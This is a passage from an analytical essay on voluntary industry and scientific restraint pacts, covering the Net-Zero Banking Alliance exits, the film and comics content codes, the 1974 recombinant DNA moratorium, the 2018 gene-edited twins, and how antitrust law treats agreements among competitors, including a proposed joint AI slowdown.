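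The alliance grew from 43 members in 2021 to nearly 150 at its peak. *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (Levy and Kaplan, 2025) puts the members' assets in 2024 at about $74 trillion, more than 40 percent of the world's banking assets.

The Net Zero Banking Alliance's largest American members had resisted stricter rules long before they left. In 2022, JPMorgan and Bank of America were among several banks that reportedly threatened to quit over tougher enforcement of targets. The alliance then said it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. It adjusted its rules again in 2024 to keep the big banks.

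Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) on December 6, 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley left next, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. JPMorgan was the last of the six largest US banks to leave, in early January. Canada's six largest banks followed. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO calculated in *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?* that the December and January departures reduced the members' total assets by 22 percent. Five of the six Japanese members had left by April, according to Jezebel's *Big Banks Don't See Upside in Climate Promises Anymore*.

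The alliance responded in April 2025 by dropping the requirement that members align their lending with a limit of 1.5°C on global warming. Large banks then stopped leaving for a while, according to Trade Treasury Payments, but HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. Meanwhile Triodos, a Dutch bank with stricter climate policies, had left because it thought the standards were too weak. When members differ this much, there may be no set of rules that suits them all, because every concession to reluctant members gives committed ones less reason to stay.

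On August 27 the alliance suspended its activities and asked the remaining members whether to replace it with published guidance. They agreed, and the alliance closed on October 3, 2025.

### Competition or politics

The timing suggests that politics drove the big American banks' exits, though none of them said so publicly. Republican politicians, many of them state attorneys general, had spent two years accusing members of climate alliances of breaching antitrust law. After the election that threat became more serious, and all six banks left within about five weeks. European banks stayed until July or later. According to Mortgage Professional America's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance*, the head of the alliance's secretariat acknowledged the difficult political environment in a letter to members on December 31 and predicted more American exits.

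Levy and Kaplan argue that the banks needed little pressure to leave. They interviewed more than 80 executives from financial institutions, activist groups and oil and gas companies, and concluded that fossil fuels were too profitable to abandon. They report that European banks that sharply cut their fossil fuel lending lost the business to other banks and private lenders. Membership was also becoming more demanding, because newer standards called for specific plans and timelines. Executives could expect clients to complain about the paperwork and activists to accuse them of hypocrisy, and get little in return.

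The quarrels of 2022 support their account, because the president at the time favored climate policy. A campaigner quoted by Mongabay said banks became hesitant as the deadlines for detailed plans approached, which also supports the account.

One weakness of the competitive explanation is that members seem to have given up very little business, so they had little to win back by leaving. A study that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights described in *Why a Net-Zero Pledge Nets Zero Progress* (2024) found members just as likely as other banks to offer favorable terms to companies implicated in climate change. Levy and Kaplan themselves report that major banks' oil and gas lending reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024, and Goldman Sachs did not leave until December of that year. Banks could still have wanted to leave to avoid stricter rules in the future.

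Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2 percent when they joined, which suggests that investors at first expected membership to cost the banks money. Later signings and exits had no significant effect on share prices, and investors seem to have stopped expecting membership to change what a bank did.

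Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and also found no average gain for those that left, though American leavers tended to do better than others. On several exit dates, however, shares of the banks that remained in the alliance fell, as one would expect if each departure made staying more costly, as in the example of the four firms. This doesn't prove that one exit caused the next, because American banks facing the same attorneys general might have left in the same weeks regardless of what the others did.

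The order in which the banks left does not fully separate the two causes either. The banks most exposed to Republican pressure were also among the world's top 20 lenders to fossil fuel companies. Three small American members, among them Amalgamated Bank, were still in the alliance in early January, but they had less oil business to protect and had also attracted less political attention. Most plausibly, American politics determined when the exits began and which banks left first. The alliance could not withstand that pressure because membership was worth so little to most banks, and it would have been worth even less under rules that made them lose business.

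Banks that left the alliance could keep their own targets. By March 2025 Wells Fargo had abandoned its targets while the other five large American banks had kept theirs, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* found that 36 large banks around the world had reduced their ambitions overall in the past three years. None of the banks it had assessed throughout that time set a new target for 2030 in 2026. But target-setting had peaked in 2022 and 2023, so the decline began before the first big bank left the alliance.

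## Content codes backed by distributors: films and comics

A Hollywood studio that broke the film industry's Production Code in the late 1930s risked losing the theaters where films earned most of their money, whereas a bank that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance could keep all its clients. Theaters could uphold the Code by refusing to show films that broke it, just as broadcasters could uphold the ban on liquor commercials by refusing to air them.

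A gatekeeper reduces what a defector earns from the start, whereas retaliation by rivals comes later and hurts everyone. Suppose a studio makes a profit of 10 from a film that follows the code, and could make a forbidden film that costs 8 and takes in 24, for a profit of 16. If theaters that would supply a quarter of that revenue refuse the film, its profit falls to 10 and the studio gains nothing by defecting. If theaters that would supply half refuse it, the profit is only 4. Even a studio that cares nothing about the future then has no reason to defect, and the other studios can keep following the code.

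A distributor or theater that enforces a code loses the income from whatever it refuses. A theater that shows a forbidden film while others turn it away may fill every seat, so these gatekeepers can face a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

### The Production Code before the seal

The studios' trade association, headed by Will Hays, published the Production Code in March 1930. It prohibited films that would lower the audience's moral standards and restricted the treatment of crime, sex and many other subjects. Hays hoped to prevent more government censorship, which the Supreme Court had allowed since 1915. The film historian Richard Maltby writes in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that more than 60 percent of domestic sales came from places with official censors. A studio could therefore save money by not filming scenes that the censors would cut.

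At first, studios did not have to submit their scripts, and they could appeal decisions to a jury of production heads from the member companies. The historian Clayton Koppes notes in *Show Stoppers* that the jury usually sided with the studio that appealed, since each juror knew that he might soon need the others' votes. The prospect of future dealings, which can help competitors keep an agreement, made this one easier to break.

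The Depression made defection more tempting because sensational films brought in cash quickly. Weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, Warner Brothers lost $14 million in 1932, and RKO and Paramount went bankrupt. The Code's administrator, Jason Joy, feared that other studios would try to outdo MGM's *Red-Headed Woman*, whose heroine sleeps her way to wealth and goes unpunished. Of the 111 films in production by September 1932, 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex.

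The threat of regulation was not enough to restrain the studios. When Hays complained about sex pictures that summer, the film executive Joe Schenck told him that producers would rather abandon the Code than obey it fully, even if every state then set up a censorship board.

### What changed in 1934

In April 1934 Catholic bishops announced the Legion of Decency, a campaign in which Catholics pledged to stay away from immoral films. Joseph Breen, who worked for Hays, had secretly helped plan the campaign, and he proposed threatening boycotts in cities where a major studio owned many theaters.

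The only large boycott took place in Philadelphia and targeted Warner Brothers, the studio that had resisted the Code most. Maltby cites reports that receipts fell by 40 percent. Koppes puts the loss at 15 to 20 percent in neighborhood theaters, which were mostly independent. He doubts that the Church could have sustained a national boycott for long. But the studios could not have survived even a short one.

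In June the association put Breen in charge of a new Production Code Administration and abolished the jury. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York, where business executives had less sympathy for producers. Each approved film would carry a seal, and members agreed not to distribute a film without one. The board also added a $25,000 fine, which Maltby considers to have been only for show. Nobody tried to collect it, and doing so would probably have broken antitrust law.

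The seal was powerful because the studios controlled the best theaters. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948), the five largest studios had interests in just over 17 percent of American theaters in 1945, but those theaters paid 45 percent of the film rental that the eight main distributors received. In cities of more than 100,000 people, at least 70 percent of first-run theaters, which showed new films first and charged the most, had ties to the five studios. If the forbidden film in the earlier example lost 45 percent of its revenue, its profit would fall from 16 to about 5.

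No studio could avoid this by relying on its own theaters. Warner's were concentrated in Pennsylvania, those of MGM's parent company in New York and New England, and Paramount's in the Midwest and South. Each studio needed its rivals' theaters to reach the whole country, and none made enough films to keep its own theaters busy. This mutual dependence probably helped keep the gatekeepers themselves from defecting, because a company that showed a rival's forbidden film would have weakened a system it relied on.

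Breen's office also had to comment on scripts within 72 hours, so a studio usually learned about a problem before spending much on the film. The office then reviewed the finished film before the public saw it, so it could detect violations with almost no delay.

In 1946 the producer Howard Hughes asked a federal court to stop the association from revoking the seal of his western *The Outlaw* over its advertising. He claimed that more than 90 percent of theaters refused films without a seal. In *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc*, Judge John Bright (1946) answered that Hughes had not shown a single such refusal and that many unsealed films were playing around the country. *The Outlaw* still had its seal, so no theater had yet had reason to refuse it for lacking one. But the ruling suggests that the seal had less hold on theaters than Hughes claimed, though his own distribution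 contract required one.

### How sharp the break was

The Code's rules stayed much the same in 1934 while enforcement changed, which allows a before-and-after comparison, though Maltby thinks the usual contrast is exaggerated. The association had made script submission compulsory in 1931 and forced studios to rework several films in 1933. Breen had won over most of the studios by March 1934, before the bishops announced the Legion. Accounts of a lawless early period tend to rely on about 25 films, roughly 1 percent of Hollywood's output in those years. The industry encouraged that story because the appearance of sudden reform helped it fend off groups that still wanted federal regulation.

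The economy also improved. Attendance may have returned to 80 million a week by 1936, and profitable studios have less need to take risks. Still, earlier attempts to tighten the Code had not lasted, and Joy was complaining about a wave of sex films within three months of the 1931 reform. After 1934 the studios argued with Breen over details, but no major studio released a film in defiance of the Code for nearly twenty years.

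### Losing the theaters

In May 1948 the Supreme Court upheld findings that the studios had fixed ticket prices and illegally restrained competition among theaters, and it told the lower court to reconsider whether they should have to sell their theaters. Paramount then agreed to separate its theaters from the rest of its business. The judgment in *United States v. Paramount Pictures Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York) required the new theater company to give up its interest in at least 774 of them. The case led to the breakup of the system that had enforced the Code, though it had little to do with what films showed.

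Theaters were also becoming more desperate for customers. Weekly attendance reached as many as 90 million during the war but fell by half by the mid-1950s as people stayed home to watch television. According to Koppes, foreign films, which offered things Hollywood did not, rose from 19 percent of the features that the major companies showed in 1946 to 43 percent in 1956. In 1952 the Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to films, which made government censorship less of a threat.

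The next year Breen refused a seal to Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy with a lot of talk about seduction and virginity but no actual seduction. United Artists released it anyway. The company temporarily left the trade association to avoid the fine, according to *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of film censorship in the 1950s.

*The Moon Is Blue* cost $400,000 to make and earned $3.5 million in rentals, the distributor's share of ticket sales, in the United States and Canada, according to an encyclopedia entry on the film. Its promoters claimed in a Motion Picture Daily advertisement (1953) that more than 3,300 theaters had taken in over $8.5 million in 21 weeks. They had reason to exaggerate, but the trade paper Harrison's Reports (1954) gave a similar count of almost 3,500 theaters. That was less than a fifth of the number in the United States in 1945. Most theaters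 apparently never showed the film, but it cost so little that it could profit without them, and the controversy sold tickets at the theaters that did show it.

Other producers soon tested the Code. In 1955 United Artists and Preminger announced that they would release *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about drug addiction, without a seal. That August Breen's successor, Geoffrey Shurlock, approved a script for *Tea and Sympathy*, which his office had resisted for almost two years because of its treatment of homosexuality and adultery. The historian Jerold Simmons suspects that Shurlock compromised because he feared losing his authority. The Code lasted many years after the studios lost control of theaters, but mostly because the association demanded less and less of the studios. The association loosened the written rules in 1956 and replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968.

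### The Comics Code

Wholesalers delivered most comics to newsstands along with other magazines. After the Senate held hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency in 1954, publishers formed a trade association and adopted a code with 41 provisions and a seal of approval. The Senate subcommittee rejected government censorship and left the matter to the industry, according to the Library of Congress (2022).

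*Operation Clean Up* (2013) recounts that before the code existed, many wholesalers were already refusing the comics of William Gaines, whose company, EC, was known for horror. Gaines called the publishers together to defend the industry, but they adopted a code he disliked, and at first he refused to join. He gave in because, as the communication scholar Amy Nyberg writes, wholesalers would handle only approved comics, with exceptions for Dell and Classics Illustrated. He resigned in October 1955 after a dispute over a story, then closed his comics business and concentrated on *Mad*, which was not subject to the code because it was a magazine.

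Wholesalers could keep a publisher that rejected the code off most newsstands, whether or not it belonged to the association. This is a major advantage of gatekeepers, since an ordinary pact cannot control outsiders. The vitamin cartels, for example, could not stop Chinese producers from selling vitamins.

That power also gave large publishers a selfish reason to support the code. In *Self-Regulation through Distribution* (2015), Shawna Kidman argues that they used it to push aside smaller competitors with weaker access to distribution. Comics sales fell from 80 million copies a month in 1954 to 40 million in 1955, and more than half of the publishers had closed by 1956. Other writers often blame the crash on the public campaign against comics, but Kidman thinks trouble in the market also helped bring about the code. Nyberg likewise mentions distribution problems and competition from television.

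In 1971 Marvel published three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* that dealt with drug abuse and did not carry the seal. ComicsAlliance credits the publicity with prompting the first major changes to the code. Nyberg, using the association's files, finds that publishers had already drafted a looser code in December 1970, after the association refused Marvel's request to publish the issues. The association added rules on drugs after the controversy. Marvel promised that all its later comics would carry the seal, so this open breach did not lead it to leave the code.

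A new way of selling comics did more lasting damage to the code. Specialist distributors began taking orders from comics shops and supplying them directly, and neither the distributors nor the shops insisted on the seal, so new publishers could reach buyers without it. Marc Oxoby, in *Comics Code Authority*, mentions Image and Dark Horse among those that refused to submit to the code. Even members of the association created separate lines for the shops and did not send them for review.

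Marvel left the Comics Code in 2001 and began rating its own comics. DC and Archie, the last publishers to use the Code's seal, dropped it in 2011. By then the seal had shrunk to a tiny mark on the cover, as Paul Gravett's *Seal of Approval* shows with two issues of *Superman* from 1955 and 2011.

### Distribution or changing taste

Both histories suggest that a content code lasts as long as its gatekeepers control access to enough buyers and have their own reasons to refuse work it forbids. But perhaps both codes would have ended anyway, because Americans came to accept franker films and comics. The success of *The Moon Is Blue* fits this explanation, as do the revisions of 1956 and 1971. As tastes change, theater owners also expect fewer protests and so have less reason to turn films away.

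Demand for forbidden material cannot be the whole explanation, because it was already strong when the codes took hold. Mae West's films had been hits shortly before the studios introduced the seal. Horror comics were very lucrative when publishers dropped them in 1954, according to Middle Tennessee State University's history of comics censorship.

In film, the effects of changing taste and distribution are hard to separate. Between 1948 and 1953, the studios began to lose their theaters, television took away much of the audience, and the Supreme Court weakened government censorship, while attitudes to sex were also changing.

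Comics allow a better comparison, because the same publishers sold approved comics on newsstands and unapproved ones in specialist shops during the same years. Public taste in general cannot explain that difference. But the two outlets may have attracted different readers, and some unapproved comics were meant for adults. Changing taste would probably have loosened both codes anyway, but publishers could ignore the Comics Code altogether only once they had another way to reach readers.

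## A short pause with shared beliefs: the recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Unlike the film industry, they had no seal of approval to withhold, and nobody inspected laboratories or threatened fines. The pause lasted about seven months, and the group's leader later wrote that every scientist had respected it.

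### From a private halt to a public request

Before the moratorium, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, suspended an experiment on his own. His laboratory planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors, and his graduate student Janet Mertz would then put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard of the plan and warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to make such combinations, and she sterilized hers instead of putting them into bacteria.

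Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford went ahead, using the easier method to combine bacterial genes, which then multiplied inside *E. coli*. Boyer announced this in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the letter public. It warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem.

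The Academy turned to Berg. By then scientists were phoning him for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the hazards at all, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Time's *Doomsday* reported that some wanted to do the same kind of tumor-virus experiment he had given up. His committee met in April 1974 and decided to ask for a temporary halt.

The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists to defer two types of experiment.

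- Type 1 was making new plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, if these might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. It also included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
- Type 2 was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

The letter still allowed scientists to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA, although it said they should not do so "lightly". Boyer, Cohen and Berg's student John Morrow had recently copied frog genes in bacteria this way, and their result had raised hopes that bacteria could make insulin. The letter therefore allowed the work with the most obvious commercial promise to continue.

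The letter set no end date. It asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were ways to stop the new DNA from spreading. But it called for an international meeting early the next year, and it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to draw up guidelines.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California in late February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work should resume with safeguards, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside them. With these safeguards, scientists could again link animal-virus DNA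 to plasmids. They would still defer cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The new rules also restricted work that the 1974 letter had left to each scientist's judgment. Anyone cloning unidentified DNA from mammals or birds now needed weakened bacteria that were still under development, so some laboratories faced a wait longer than the moratorium itself. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure and had signed the letter, later recalled a delay of a couple of years before he could do the experiments he wanted.

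The NIH adopted interim rules at once and issued full guidelines in mid-1976, which set four levels of laboratory containment and three of biological containment. At the second biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Laboratories had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, so American academics no longer relied only on one another's promises.

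### Did everyone comply?

Berg (2004), who had led the effort, wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine uses the same words. Neither describes any check on compliance. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the claim can only mean that no violation came to light.

The lack of known violations is still some evidence of compliance, because scientists do experiments largely in order to publish them, and a paper on a forbidden experiment would have exposed its authors. A cartel member that gives a secret discount, by contrast, never has to announce it. But a laboratory could have done the work during the pause and published it afterward, with a head start over its rivals.

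Something similar may have happened under the later guidelines. In early 1977, while racing to clone the rat insulin gene, Axel Ullrich and colleagues at UCSF used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Accounts differ on how innocent this was. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, they learned of the mistake on March 1 and destroyed the bacteria on March 19, after the laboratory's head consulted an NIH official. Yi writes that UCSF scientists discovered the breach on February 4 and kept working with the clones. The team repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid and announced its success in May without mentioning the breach. The new experiment had taken only three weeks, so some people suspected that the team had not done it as the published paper described.

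Rumors of the breach spread, and the journal Science reported it the same year. Researchers in the field gossiped enough that a serious violation in 1974 would probably have come out too. But the UCSF team had already published its paper by the time the breach became public, so the absence of suspicious papers is only weak evidence that everyone obeyed the moratorium.

The moratorium's leaders also could not know what governments did in secret. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) notes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a clandestine biological weapons program and that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved. It does not say that the program carried out any of the deferred experiments during the moratorium. Compliance among scientists who published their work was probably very high, but nobody has shown that it was universal.

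### Why scientists held back

Berg's earlier decision to stop alone gave his rivals an opening. Boyer and Cohen moved ahead with materials that did not come from viruses, and Morrow joined them without telling Berg, whose group lost the chance to be first to clone a gene. In 1974, by contrast, Boyer and Cohen signed the letter too, and another signer, David Baltimore, set aside his own polio studies. The scientists who could have gained most from defecting had now publicly promised not to. A leader's sacrifice seems to have restrained rivals only when the leading rivals made it as well, though the Academy's backing and publication in three major journals must also have helped.

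The request was also narrow. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. A laboratory that complied could continue most of its research.

The expected length of the pause probably mattered just as much. If everyone waits seven months, competing scientists stay in roughly the same order, so a joint delay sets each of them back much less than waiting alone would. But a lone defector could have used those months to make a discovery first, and no later punishment could have undone that. Some might also have been tempted to defect as the pause neared its end, but these scientists expected to keep judging one another's papers and grant applications long after Asilomar.

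A much longer pause might not have held. Watson was already calling himself a "jackass" for signing, and at Asilomar he wanted to lift the moratorium whether or not the conference agreed on guidelines.

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks the field's small size made a voluntary consensus easier. But the number of capable laboratories was growing quickly, and Berg said the new technique "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Small size may have mattered mainly because the leading scientists knew each other and supplied each other's materials, which they could refuse to share. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that cut the DNA, and other scientists were asking Berg and Cohen for plasmids. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis had already wanted to limit who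 received his hybrid viruses, and his superiors agreed. Suppliers could not have kept such control for long because, as Berg recalled, all the necessary chemicals were on sale.

Laboratory staff would be the first exposed to anything dangerous. When Berg had his own staff tested in 1973, everyone had antibodies to SV40, so all had been exposed to the virus, though nobody had become ill. Such fear can stop a scientist regardless of what competitors do. But Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that their colleagues thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. A scientist who thinks this way has good reason to support a moratorium and little fear of breaking it. Lawyers at Asilomar frightened the participants by explaining their liability for accidents, but this happened on the last evening of the conference, so it helps explain the guidelines and not the pause.

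Dependence on the NIH also explains the guidelines better than it explains the moratorium. Grace points out that the NIH did not enforce the pause. Scientists may still have hesitated to annoy the agency that funded them, but it has no such influence over researchers with other sources of money. After 1980 the US government in effect stopped funding research on in vitro fertilization, and private centers continued it with patients' fees and donations. Cook-Deegan concludes that by withholding funding the government lost the ability to control or even monitor this research.

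Many scientists also feared that outsiders would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Congress had considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA by 1978, but none became law. The threat gave the profession a reason to act, but it gave any one laboratory a weaker reason to comply, because each could free ride on the others' restraint.

Hardly anyone was making money from gene cloning in 1974. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first company built on the technique, in 1976, and its race against academic laboratories to clone the insulin gene strained compliance with the guidelines. A journalist who worked in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the guidelines, which applied to natural DNA, by having an insulin gene built from chemicals.

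Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle disputes in which people had strong economic interests. But according to Grace, companies followed the guidelines more carefully than most academic laboratories, although no rule required them to, because they could afford better safety measures and had strong reasons to adopt them. The UCSF breach happened in a university, and competition to be first may have done more damage than the profit motive alone.

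### Temptation or trust?

The explanations differ on whether scientists needed to trust one another. In the earlier two-party example, each party earns 10 if both restrain and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 16 and the other earns 1. Suppose a scientist thinks a forbidden experiment might infect the laboratory's own staff, and subtracts 7 from the value of defecting to account for this risk. Defecting is then worth 9 if the other party restrains and −3 if it defects. Restraint is worth more in both cases (10 and 1), so this scientist would hold back without any agreement.

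Now suppose the penalty of 7 is the contempt of colleagues, and a scientist faces it only for going ahead while the others wait. Defecting is again worth 9 if the other party holds back, but only 4 if the other party defects too. The scientist now does best by doing whatever the other party does, as in an assurance game.

The history fits the second version better. Specialists had heard about the dangers since 1971, and many continued their experiments until a public request made it shameful to do so. The letter must also have changed some minds about the risk, since some of the people phoning Berg had never considered it. Some scientists, like Watson, came to regard the danger as negligible, and only their colleagues' opinion kept them from facing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

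The voting at Asilomar shows how hard it is to tell conviction from social pressure. The organizers expected to lose and at first did not want a vote, but when they held one, no more than five or six people opposed any part of their statement. Henry Bourne, who wrote a history of the period, drew on Cohen's and Boyer's recollections to argue that many participants had been afraid to say what they thought. If he is right, the scientists shared fewer beliefs than the vote suggests, and the agreement held partly because each overestimated the others' support for it.

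### The patent and the limits of the debate

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's patents, had learned of the value of gene cloning from a newspaper article in May. Cohen submitted the invention to Reimers's office on June 24, about a month before the letter appeared with his and Boyer's signatures.

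The patent application did not break the moratorium. It covered experiments that Cohen and Boyer had already published, and the legal deadline for filing was close. Cohen said he would not profit personally and later promised that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines to get a license. In principle that would have made the university a gatekeeper, but Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled how anyone used the technique.

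The patent could still have ended the agreement by raising suspicion about the scientists' motives, even if nobody had broken a rule. Berg was horrified when he learned of it a few weeks before Asilomar. Cobb thinks that if it had become widely known, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a scheme to get rich. Only a few people at the conference seem to have known about it.

Other critics say the scientists defined the risk to suit themselves. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and of weapons. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss the research's social consequences, but did not. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants assessed only the dangers of experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. Berg replied that the other problems were still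 far off, while scientists were already planning these experiments.

The critics have a point, since an agreement on laboratory hazards let the scientists keep control of the larger decisions. But unlike treaties that everyone obeys because they require nothing, the moratorium stopped work that Baltimore and others were able to do and about to start.

The narrow agenda in 1975 also made agreement possible. At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, 300 people from six continents discussed a much wider range of subjects, including biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the rights of Indigenous peoples. They produced 27 separate statements, each of which needed the support of only about a tenth of the participants. Cobb, who attended, observes that the 1975 meeting had a single limited aim that a vote could settle. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility*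 that Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, which outlived its particular rules.

### The gene-edited children of 2018

Scientists had long been wary of making genetic changes that a person's children would inherit. By the 1990s Germany had made this a crime, and the NIH's advisory committee would not consider proposals to do it. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

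In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators later reported that he had raised his own funds and forged an ethics approval. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Most of the conditions that favored compliance in 1974 were missing. The norm against editing embryos was indefinite, and most of the scientists who endorsed it had no plans to create children from edited embryos, so they gave up little by waiting. Gene editing had become cheap, and fertility clinics around the world could handle embryos. The danger was to the children, not the laboratory's staff. He Jiankui did not depend on a funder that would have stopped him.

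Because so many conditions differed, the case cannot show which one mattered most. It does show a weakness in relying on colleagues' disapproval. He Jiankui worked in secret until the girls were born and then announced the result himself, apparently expecting praise. Several American scientists had known something of his plans and had not raised a public alarm. The rest of the profession could condemn him only after it was too late to undo what he had done.

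The norm survived his defection, however. Scientists around the world denounced the experiment, and a further summit in 2023 again opposed the practice. By contrast, a single violation could have defeated the main purpose of the 1974 moratorium if the bacteria had been as dangerous as its proponents feared.

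## What the law adds and what it forbids

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not restrain themselves. The prospect of a law can support a pact even if no law passes. But existing law can end a pact, because American antitrust law prohibits many agreements among competitors to hold back.

### Restraint that forestalls a rule

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled an industry that cuts pollution voluntarily so that the public will not demand a law. People who want a law must first spend resources organizing. If they do, they and the industry both lobby, and the pressure from each side shapes the resulting rule. The industry moves first, and it can prevent a campaign by giving the public enough of what it wants that organizing is no longer worthwhile.

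Suppose a campaign would win a law requiring a cut of 10 units, each worth 3 to the public and costing the industry 2. The campaign would cost the public 12, and fighting it would cost the industry 3. If the industry has already cut 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, worth 12 to the public, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. The industry spends 12 on voluntary cuts instead of 23 on fighting the campaign and complying with the law. The public's net benefit is 18 either way.

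Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which such self-regulation leaves nobody worse off. But the voluntary cut is smaller than the law would have required, because the industry does only enough to prevent the campaign.

When the threat of a law fades, voluntary restraint can shrink faster than the threat does. If a change of government means a campaign could win a cut of only 5 units, a voluntary cut of one unit is enough to prevent the campaign. The cut expected from a law has then halved, but the voluntary cut has fallen by five-sixths. The distillers ended their advertising ban after the threat of a law had faded, and NBC dropped liquor commercials in 2002 when Congress applied pressure again.

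Maxwell and colleagues tested the model by comparing toxic emissions across American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They measured the threat of new laws by membership in conservation groups, since people who already belong to such groups can organize more easily. Emissions fell faster in states with more members, as the model predicts. But companies in those states may also have faced greener customers or stricter local officials, so the comparison is only moderate evidence that fear of new laws caused the cuts.

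The threat of a law also works less well on one firm than on a whole industry. Suppose ten equal firms share the voluntary cut of 6 units, at a cost of 1.2 each. If they all know that 6 units is exactly enough to prevent a law, none will skip its share, because the law would cost each firm 2.3. In practice, nobody knows how much is enough. If a firm thinks skipping its share would raise the chance of a law from zero to 10 percent, it expects to save 1.2 and lose 0.23.

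### What antitrust law condemns

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so the courts have interpreted the section to prohibit only unreasonable restraints. It applies only to agreements, so a laboratory that decides for its own reasons to delay a product does not violate it, whatever the effect on customers.

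Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, including agreements among competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. In these cases, the plaintiff does not have to prove that prices rose, and the defendants cannot argue that their agreement did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which usually has three steps.

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition.
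2. The defendants show that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff may then show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Plaintiffs seldom win under the rule of reason, so the choice between the two approaches often decides the case. Price fixers can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

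A safety motive does not automatically protect an agreement. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition and that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

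The ruling still allows competitors to cooperate on safety. The Court accepted that a profession might adopt ethical rules that improve competition, such as a rule against deceptive bids. Companies can also usually develop a common test that tells buyers which products are safe. But they cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is the danger. This is a problem for advocates of a joint AI slowdown, because their main argument is that competition pushes each company to move faster than is safe.

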